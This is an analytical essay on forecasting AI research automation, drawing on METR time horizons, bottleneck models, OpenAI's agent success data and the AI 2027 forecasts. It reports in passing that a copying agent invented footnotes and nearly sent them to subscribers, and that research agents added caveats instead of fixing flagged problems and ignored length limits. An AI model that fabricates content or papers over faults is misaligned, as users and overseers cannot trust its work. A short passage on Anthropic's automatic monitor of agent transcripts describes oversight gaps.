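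1. Going from 60% to 70% adds 0.44 to the natural logarithm of the odds of success.
2. On the MIT curve, making a task ten times as long takes away 0.27.
3. The gain therefore makes up for 0.44 ÷ 0.27 = 1.6 tenfold increases in length, or about 5.4 doublings.
4. Fifteen months divided by 5.4 is about 2.8 months per doubling.

With METR's steeper slope, the same gain in success would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues recommend following the success rate instead, and a forecaster working with a flat curve should follow it too.

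Extending their trend to 2030 gives success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks for answers of minimally sufficient quality. The range reflects differences in task length, not a margin of error. For answers at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85% to 96%, and near-perfect success takes until about 2035. They consider these success rates an upper bound, because the projections assume that progress continues at its past pace and they see reasons for it to slow. The trend can be tested soon, because it implies that the best models of autumn 2026 will have a success rate of about 77% on 90-minute tasks.

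The projection covers only text-based tasks on which a language model was likely to save time. GPT-4 screened the database and kept the 63% of tasks on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote the examples and checked that a language model could complete them using text alone, with all the necessary information in the prompt. These filters exclude physical work, opening and editing files, finding missing information, and going back and forth with colleagues. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any job family, at 69%, compared with 56% for computer and mathematical jobs. This ranking makes sense only because the study left out the physical part of repair work. So the projection does not mean that AI will do 88% to 97% of anyone's job by 2030.

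### Why a share of tasks is not a share of output

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 90 of them run ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 9, the other 10 stay the same, and the project takes 19 hours. It runs 5.3 times faster, not ten. Even if AI did the 90 hours' work instantly, the remaining 10 hours would limit the speed-up to ten times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

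overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

| Share of time sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last few percent make the most difference. Increasing the automated share from 50% to 90% raises the limit from 2 to 10, and increasing it from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 10 to 100. If the share rises steadily, output may therefore change little for a long time and then grow very quickly.

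The example also shows how to find a bottleneck task, one that AI hasn't automated and that limits the speed of the whole job. The 10 hours that AI didn't automate were a tenth of the original project but are more than half of the 19-hour version. A forecaster should look for the task that takes the most time after automation, and check again whenever another task speeds up.

If Anthropic's 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would run only 1.35 times faster. METR estimates the acceleration in Anthropic's index at 1.9 times, measured from October 2025. Several months after that date, Claude still led less than 1% of the work. Index points aren't working hours, but the comparison suggests that much of the acceleration came from AI helping with tasks that people still led. METR also found that researchers use the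 models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. In its review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR had criticized the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before full automation.

As Claude writes more code, human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a company study that found AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would shorten such a session by only about a fifth. People can offset some of the waiting by running several sessions at once, until they run out of attention. One engineer quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic.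 Its Report Explains Why* described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

### When every part is needed

Bottlenecks affect probabilities as well as speed. Suppose full automation of AI R&D requires AI to handle all six of Epoch AI's categories, and a forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of handling each one by the end of 2028. If the six are independent, the chance that AI can handle them all by then is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one general advance delivers either all six or none, the chance is 90%.

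Progress in the six categories is probably partly correlated, because the same models do all the work but some categories need abilities that others don't. A forecaster who treats the six as independent has to give each a chance of about 92% to reach Clark's 60%. Correlated progress makes it more likely that all six will be automated together, even though correlated errors made Clark's eight results weaker evidence.

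Multiplying the tasks' probabilities as if they were independent also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the job. If a job is split into sixty tasks, each with a 90% chance of being automatable, the calculation gives only a 0.2% chance that all of them are, even though splitting a job into more pieces doesn't make it harder to automate. With a long list, it is therefore better to focus on the few tasks most likely to be late and estimate how likely each is to be ready if the others are.

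In 1993, Michael Kremer proposed a model called O-ring production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the quality of every task together to determine output, so one bad task can ruin the rest. If a product requires ten tasks, each done correctly 90% of the time, the whole product is right 35% of the time. If AI raises nine of the tasks to 99%, that figure rises to 82%. Improving the tenth task to 99% would then add 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 before AI improved the others. Automation can therefore make the remaining human task more valuable.

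Charles Jones later developed the related idea of weak links, in which trouble at one point in a chain of production reduces output a great deal because other inputs can't easily replace the missing one. How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily they can. The table shows the overall gain when AI improves 90% of the inputs, under four assumptions:

| How the inputs combine | 10 times better | 100 times better |
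|---|---|---|
| No substitution: the worst input sets the pace | 1 | 1 |
| Amdahl's law: the times add up | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| Partial substitution: a weighted geometric mean | 7.9 | 63 |
| Full substitution: a weighted average | 9.1 | 90 |

The last three assumptions give fairly similar results for a tenfold improvement but differ by a factor of ten for a hundredfold improvement. We therefore can't use evidence from today's modest speed-ups to determine how much bottlenecks will matter once AI is far faster.

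### How work gets around a bottleneck

All these calculations start from a fixed way of working, but people change how they work when some tasks become easy. For example, a researcher might get the same result either by judging carefully which experiment to run or by running many more experiments and using a program to pick the best.

| Method | Coding | Judgement | Total with coding 10 times faster | Total with coding 100 times faster |
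|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful choice | 90 hours | 10 hours | 19 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Many attempts | 300 hours | 4 hours | 34 hours | 7 hours |

At first, choosing experiments carefully is quicker than trying many. Once coding is 100 times faster, trying many takes 7 hours instead of the original 100, a speedup of about 14 times. This exceeds the supposed limit of ten because the researcher has replaced some of the scarce judgement with fast coding. The method works only if a program can recognize the best result and there is enough computing power for the extra experiments.

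Anthropic already oversees its agents in a similar way. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, too many for people to watch. An automatic monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of them reach a person. This removes most of the human work, but it also means people rarely see mistakes the monitor misses.

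Reorganizing work also creates new tasks. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A task list from 2025 would have given this work too little weight. Mertens and colleagues expect AI to take some of the tasks in many jobs, while workers keep those in which they have an advantage. The effect on wages then depends on which tasks AI takes as well as how many.

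Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right. A bottleneck can hold up a job until someone finds a way around it, and a fixed list of tasks can't show whether anyone will. For AI research, the best evidence is partly secret. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Clark's claim that the pieces are in place must be true of those contributions too, and the share of work that Claude leads could rise a lot before it includes them.

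## Correcting for the difference between tests and real work

The parts of a job that AI can't yet do are often the parts nobody has managed to turn into a test, so test scores can greatly overstate how well AI does ordinary work. A forecaster has to estimate how large the overstatement is and whether it is growing or shrinking.

### Why the two differ

AI scores at expert level on GDPval, but its economic effects have been muted. Epoch AI attributes this gap to researchers wanting benchmarks they can run quickly and often, which restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end. GDPval has this problem too, although its makers probably spent millions of dollars making it realistic.

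In February 2026, one of Epoch AI's writers tried a less rigorous check. The writer gave AI agents three tasks from the writer's own job, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and guessed when AI would succeed:

| Task | Result | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with over forty parameters | The site ran, but it lacked some features and many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
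| Write an article from supplied data | After two rounds of comments, the writer still preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | The better of two agents copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The copying takes the writer about two hours, well within the best models' five-hour time horizon at the time. The writer found articles much easier than the website but expected AI to master the website first, because it is a well-defined software task like METR's. These tasks and verdicts come from one person, but the six newer models that Epoch AI tried in November also fell short on its staff's work.

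Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Besides being scored automatically, none of the tasks involves working with or against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. In real work, a mistake can have serious consequences. While one of the agents was copying Epoch AI's article, its cursor hovered over a button that would have sent the made-up footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers.

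Differences between tests and real work could lower the whole trend line without changing its slope, and the slope would then still be useful. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that METR's chart provides almost no information about whether AI will replace many workers.

Even where mistakes are cheap, someone has to write the instructions and check the result. If a person does the task over whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

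time with AI = instructions + checking + (1 − success rate) × time to do it alone

If an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task, and instructions and checking together take half an hour, the expected time is about 2.1 hours, including the time a person spends redoing the task when the agent fails. That saves almost 30%. If instructions and checking take an hour and a half, the expected time is 3.1 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. Checking is hardest when feedback is slow or faults are easy to miss. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, according to The Next Web. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised another fourteen.

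Tests can also make AI look less useful than it is, because they usually forbid human help. At work, a person can answer an agent's question or redirect it and still save hours. Many of the long tasks that OpenAI's agents completed with such help would have counted as failures on a test.

### OpenAI's record of delegated research

The best public data on AI in real research work come from OpenAI, which has estimated how often its agents finish tasks that its researchers give them. In its report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI counts only successes without human intervention:

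| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the agents were not doing 46% of OpenAI's research. They also can't be compared with the 26% of AI R&D that Claude leads at Anthropic, because Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and allows supervision, according to The Rundown AI.

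Success varied widely between kinds of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI with others reported secondhand in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Communication and analysis are broad categories, while most of the other rows are specific tasks.

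| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not come only from better models. The effect could be large. Suppose a team assigns its agents only work on serving code, and they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring tasks, where they succeed about 80% of the time, later make up 40% of the assignments, overall success rises to about 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at either task.

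Some evidence points to a shift in this direction. In September, OpenAI reported that agent use had grown notably since January, especially for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. But it also reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. A changed mix probably explains part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, because that would take a shift about as extreme as the one in the example.

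OpenAI's method of classifying success adds more uncertainty. For the September figures, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If unclear outcomes are more common in messy work, those figures are too high. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI then changed this method for the November comparison. The two sets of figures therefore don't form a single trend line.

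Researchers at OpenAI value the agents highly despite their failures. In a survey of 101 of them, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. These questions were hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to give anything up. Still, the answers make sense if little is lost when an attempt fails, and more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once during daily peaks.

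### Do these data refute the charts?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the well-known charts overstate the length of task that AI can complete in real work. He uses company data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He puts it at about 9 minutes inside Google, based on a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. For OpenAI he gets 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

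Naam also argues that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend predicts. He concludes that the charts are misleading about both AI's current level and its rate of growth, and that forecasters should switch to real-world data now that such data exist.

He is right about the level, but the factor of 33 overstates how wrong METR's measurements are. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives almost nine hours, but that figure is converted from index points, not measured by METR. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though for an older model.

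The human times may not be comparable either. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, that difference alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The two sources also count failures differently. Nobody interrupts an agent in METR's tests, but a researcher at OpenAI might step in to change the plan or save time, even if the agent would have finished the task.

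Naam notes that METR and *AI 2027* had both expected a gap before these data came out. Lifland allowed for it in his very wide range of target horizons. A large gap is therefore a reason to prefer the longer targets in that range, but it doesn't refute the method.

The claim about growth matters more, because steady doubling would close even a 33-fold gap after five doublings. We can check it roughly with OpenAI's published success rates. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the two bands, as typical task lengths, and draw METR's kind of logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

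| Horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data support different conclusions depending on the success rate used. At 50% success, the doubling time isn't much longer than the 3.6 months METR found on its newest tasks, while at 80% there is hardly any growth, as Naam says. The October figure matches his 16 minutes, but this is partly a coincidence, since this curve includes none of his adjustments.

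The 80% row is much less reliable. It depends on extending the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter band, and short tasks may fail for different reasons. For example, a better model may not help if a researcher's request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. If 10% of requests would fail with any model for such reasons, the October horizon for the rest is 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam's own comparison covers only June to October, which is about one doubling on METR's trend. A change in what researchers delegate could easily hide a doubling of that size or create the appearance of one.

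iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam's rule of thumb is that the horizon doubles with every five points. At that rate, the 80% horizon should have grown about 3.8-fold in seven months. On the fitted curves, it grew 1.3-fold, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold.

Naam's argument is strongest as a warning about reliability. Agents at OpenAI now complete many more long tasks, but it isn't clear that they have become much more dependable on short ones. This is a serious problem for forecasts that assume nobody checks the work. The data give much less reason to doubt that AI will keep taking on longer tasks under supervision.

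### Research that nobody can score automatically

OpenAI's task types are mostly engineering and routine analysis. For the November update, METR also tested work that depends on judgement. It asked AI models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

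These results show that the same generation of models can manage a week of software work and still fail at a task that METR's staff do as part of their jobs. But neither result gives a forecaster a trend. A count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs improve, then rise quickly once they are good enough to use. Scores for how close each design came to being useful would be more informative.

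METR had already seen this contrast inside AI companies. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program or searching for security flaws, but are significantly weaker at strategic judgement. The software result is also evidence against treating 16 minutes as the limit of what agents can do in real work.

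Kirgis and colleagues tested a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the method, which the researchers call a shadow evaluation:

1. The authors of two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions.
2. AI agents received the questions, thousands of dollars for computing and model use, and six days to write a paper on each.
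3. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers.

Because the human papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have memorized the answers or found them online. The agents handled the engineering, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. The research team then spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. When their own AI reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of doing better experiments.

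Some of the failures look easier to fix. Both agents ignored explicit limits on the paper's length and stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much was left. Companies can train models to follow instructions and use their budgets, but it is harder to train them to recognize when a promising idea deserves a second attempt.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. These faults could make a good paper look mediocre, but there are problems in the logs that don't depend on the reviewers' taste. The study is therefore good evidence that agents in mid-2026 couldn't do such research dependably, but weak evidence about how long that will last.

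There are early signs of change at OpenAI. According to Infobae, its researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea had been theirs but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Recollections of who thought of what are unreliable even between human colleagues, but these concern the ability to come up with ideas, which most of Clark's evidence leaves out.

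### From finished tasks to finished products

A forecaster can avoid the problems of scoring single tasks by measuring how much people produce with and without AI. METR did this in a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, which much better ones have since replaced.

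It has become harder to run such a trial again. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that programmers left some work out of the follow-up study because they expected AI to speed it up. Leaving out the tasks on which AI helps most makes the measured benefit too small. Many programmers also run several agents at once on different tasks, so they can finish four three-hour tasks in one afternoon even though the time per task hasn't fallen. METR is changing the study's design and looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of the agents' transcripts.

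Counting output avoids the timing problem, but the result depends heavily on the choice of output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). By Amdahl's law, a 2.8-fold speed-up in coding would produce 1.3 times as many releases if coding took about a third of the time needed for a release. The rest could be design, review and testing. Downloads also depend on demand for software, so they might not rise even if AI made programmers far more productive.

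According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR discounted the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

These results favour correcting for each stage separately. A forecast about coding activity needs only a small reduction from the trend in coding tests. A forecast about finished products needs a larger reduction, and a forecast about research done without people also has to allow for agents' lack of judgement in the shadow evaluations.

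### Lower level, slower rate or fixed delay

A forecaster can make the correction in three ways:

- Lower the starting level, if AI does worse in real work by a constant factor. Missing context and unfamiliar projects are plausible causes.
- Use a slower growth rate, if the abilities that real work needs are improving more slowly than test scores. Judgement and reliability may be examples.
- Add a fixed delay, if the ability arrives on time but people need months or years to check it, trust it and reorganize their work around it.

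The comparison starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 and the 3.6-month doubling time from METR's new tasks. OpenAI's October data give a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, which is 18 times shorter, and a doubling time of 5 months. The one-year delay is only an example.

| Correction | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | April 2027 | May 2028 |
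| Level 18 times lower | July 2028 | August 2029 |
| Doubling every 5 months | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| Fixed delay of one year | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Lower level and slower rate together | April 2029 | October 2030 |

The lower level delays both targets by 15 months, because closing an 18-fold gap takes about 4.2 doublings however far away the target is. The slower rate delays the near target by three months and the far one by eight. So the level matters more for targets in the next year or two, while the growth rate matters more for distant ones.

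A lower level of ability on real work has the same effect on a forecast as a fixed delay if the pace of progress stays constant, but not if AI research speeds up. If the doubling time halved, the 18-fold gap would take seven and a half months to close instead of 15, but a company that needs a year to approve a new system would still need a year. Forecasters who expect a feedback loop in AI research should therefore keep delays caused by people separate from gaps in ability.

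On the pessimistic reading of OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon is 16 minutes and doubles every 19 months, so it would not reach one working month until about 2041. With a doubling time of 5 months from the same starting point, it would get there in 2030. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing success rates for short tasks over several more months, with the mix of work held constant.

It is also easy to correct for the same gap twice. Lifland's long targets already allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real engineering, so a forecaster who uses them shouldn't lower the starting level for that reason as well. The right correction depends on the event being forecast. People can choose the experiments for an automated coder, so weak research judgement delays its arrival much less than it delays Clark's event.

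At Clark's deadline, the end of 2028, the uncorrected trend line reaches about 8,600 hours, or more than four working years. Corrected to the lower level and slower rate, it reaches about 106 hours, or less than three working weeks. If the first figure is right, AI could plausibly do the engineering for a new model alone, but the second would make that doubtful.

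## Turning trends into dates and probabilities

A forecaster who can't decide whether AI will manage tasks of 8,600 hours or 106 hours by the end of 2028 can keep both figures and estimate how likely each is. Many published forecasts don't do this. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time will keep doubling every 170 days, reaching one month in four years. Its author wasn't very confident about extending a trend that far, but a single date doesn't show that doubt.

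### From one line to a distribution

Turning a line into a probability takes four steps:

1. Choose a threshold, the level at which the event should happen.
2. Give every uncertain quantity a range of values instead of a single one.
3. Draw one value from each range at random, calculate the date, and repeat thousands of times. The share of dates before the deadline is the model's probability.
4. Adjust that probability for whatever the model leaves out.

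A small version needs no computer. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon in September 2026 and uses three possible thresholds with METR's three doubling times from January 2026:

| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
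| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | November 2028 | November 2029 | June 2031 |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2028 is six in nine, or 67%, and the median date is September 2028. But equal likelihood is an assumption. A forecaster who rules out the one-month threshold because agents do worse in real work has six combinations left. Three of those meet the deadline, so the chance falls to 50%.

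The table also leaves out pauses, a collapse in funding, and the possibility that long coding tasks aren't enough for research. A 20% chance that one of these pushes the event past 2028 would lower the original 67% to 53%. This correction is pure judgement, and it changes the answer about as much as the choice of threshold does.

### The two methods behind AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this type accompanied the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). Lifland and Jurkovic used two simulations to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

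The first extended the trend in METR's time horizon. METR had used a threshold of one working month, partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that METR's trend since 2019 reaches one month in 2030, and the faster trend since 2024 reaches it in 2027. A superhuman coder is a more demanding milestone, so Lifland and Jurkovic set their own thresholds. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland thought a coder would need to manage six months of real work. He converted this to ten years on METR's tasks because he expected them to be much easier than real ones.

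They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that doublings would stay equally long, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. With all other values at their medians, the thresholds and shapes give these dates:

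| Threshold | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 1.5 working months | August 2027 | December 2028 | Early 2031 |
| Lifland, 10 working years | April 2028 | April 2031 | Early 2039 |

The simulation then added time for making the system faster and cheaper than people (4 months at the median), subtracted 1.2 months because companies have unreleased models, and shortened the wait because AI would speed up research along the way.

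The second method started from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks whose scores can keep rising above the human level. The best system scored about 0.6, and Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, which beats about 95% of human attempts. Using a logistic curve, they forecast saturation in 2026. They then added their estimates of the time needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases. The median estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch's forecasters.

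The two methods are less independent than they look, because both rely on METR's doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic each used it to calculate the largest gap in their lists, the time needed to reach longer tasks (18 and 16 months, respectively). If the doubling time is wrong, both methods will be wrong in the same direction.

| Forecaster | Time-horizon method | Benchmark and gaps | Overall forecast |
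|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Lifland, May 2025 revision | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | not given |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The years are medians, with 80% intervals in brackets. Lifland's overall median was two or three years later than the median from either of his models because he also considered things they left out, such as geopolitics and the economy. The forecast assumed no catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains.

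None of the overall medians is 2027, the year in the scenario's title. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Many readers took the title as a prediction that the event would probably happen by 2027, which is a much stronger claim than that 2027 was the most likely year.

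### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of these models, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. A curve that starts in March 2025 therefore passes every threshold, however long, by December 2028. The starting level doesn't change this, so an AI system that could only do 15-second tasks in March 2025 would also have an infinite horizon by December 2028. Lifland gave this shape a 45% weight, so in nearly half of his simulations the measurements had little effect on the forecast.

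Titotal also objected that the fitted curve for RE-Bench hardly affected the second method. The forecasters looked at the curve and then entered their own ranges for the saturation date. Lifland's range went from September 2025 to January 2031.

The authors accepted some of the technical criticisms but defended the use of judgement. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and argue that this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also disclosed a mistake in the code. In one example, the faulty formula had AI speeding up progress by a factor of 3.06 at the halfway point, when the correct factor was 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the mistake made the median about nine months too early.

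Titotal was right that the simulations added less than their detail suggested, because most of the result came from the weight given to one curve shape. No measurement could settle that weight in 2025. But this doesn't show that the dates were too early. A model that gave 90% of the weight to constant doubling times would have produced later dates, and those would also have depended mostly on a judgement about curve shape.

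### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The project replaced both methods in December 2025. Its new model uses the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then simulates how fast companies will reach that amount as their computing power, staff and AI assistance grow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that the new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model did. A Japanese trade press article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), gives the main forecast dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence.

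一色 attributes the delay mainly to shortages of power, data centres and chips. The project's own main reason was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The difference affects how to update the forecast, because news of a large data centre would weaken the first explanation, while evidence of faster research would weaken the second.

The new model still depends heavily on how much easier or harder each further doubling gets. METR has pointed out that changing this one parameter can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Anyone who runs the model should vary that parameter first and publish the results for several values.

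The dates moved earlier again during 2026. In the first-quarter update, the median for the automated coder from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason the project lists is a switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, so part of the change came from a revised set of tasks, on which the same models showed a steeper trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

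### The November 2026 update

The next update was much larger. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

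The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's estimates, the group calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They then extended several trends:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
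| Growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift that staff report, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The newsletter writer therandomarchivist, in *2027*, reports that one of these extrapolations gives a 65% chance by the end of 2027.

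Filtering means running the model many times with different parameters and keeping only the runs that match an observation, here a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026. But in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large. In the median run among these, AI already matched a typical human researcher's taste in September 2026. When the group also required runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the forecast date moved later.

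When a model gives an observation such a low probability, that is also a reason to doubt the observation. Suppose an assessment like METR's finds a speed-up of at least 1.7 in 90% of cases where there really is one, and in 10% of cases where there isn't. Someone who fully trusted the August model's 4% should then think there is only a 27% chance that the speed-up is real. Someone who put even odds on that model and an alternative that gave such a speed-up a 30% chance should think there is a 65% chance. The group's large update is reasonable if they already had serious doubts about their model, or if they think METR's figure is very unlikely to be wrong.

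It is hard to be that sure about METR's figure. METR notes that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to interpret much of what they saw, and the redactions keep outsiders from checking it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the assessment "is missing too much". Cotra, who is much more worried about rapid progress, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

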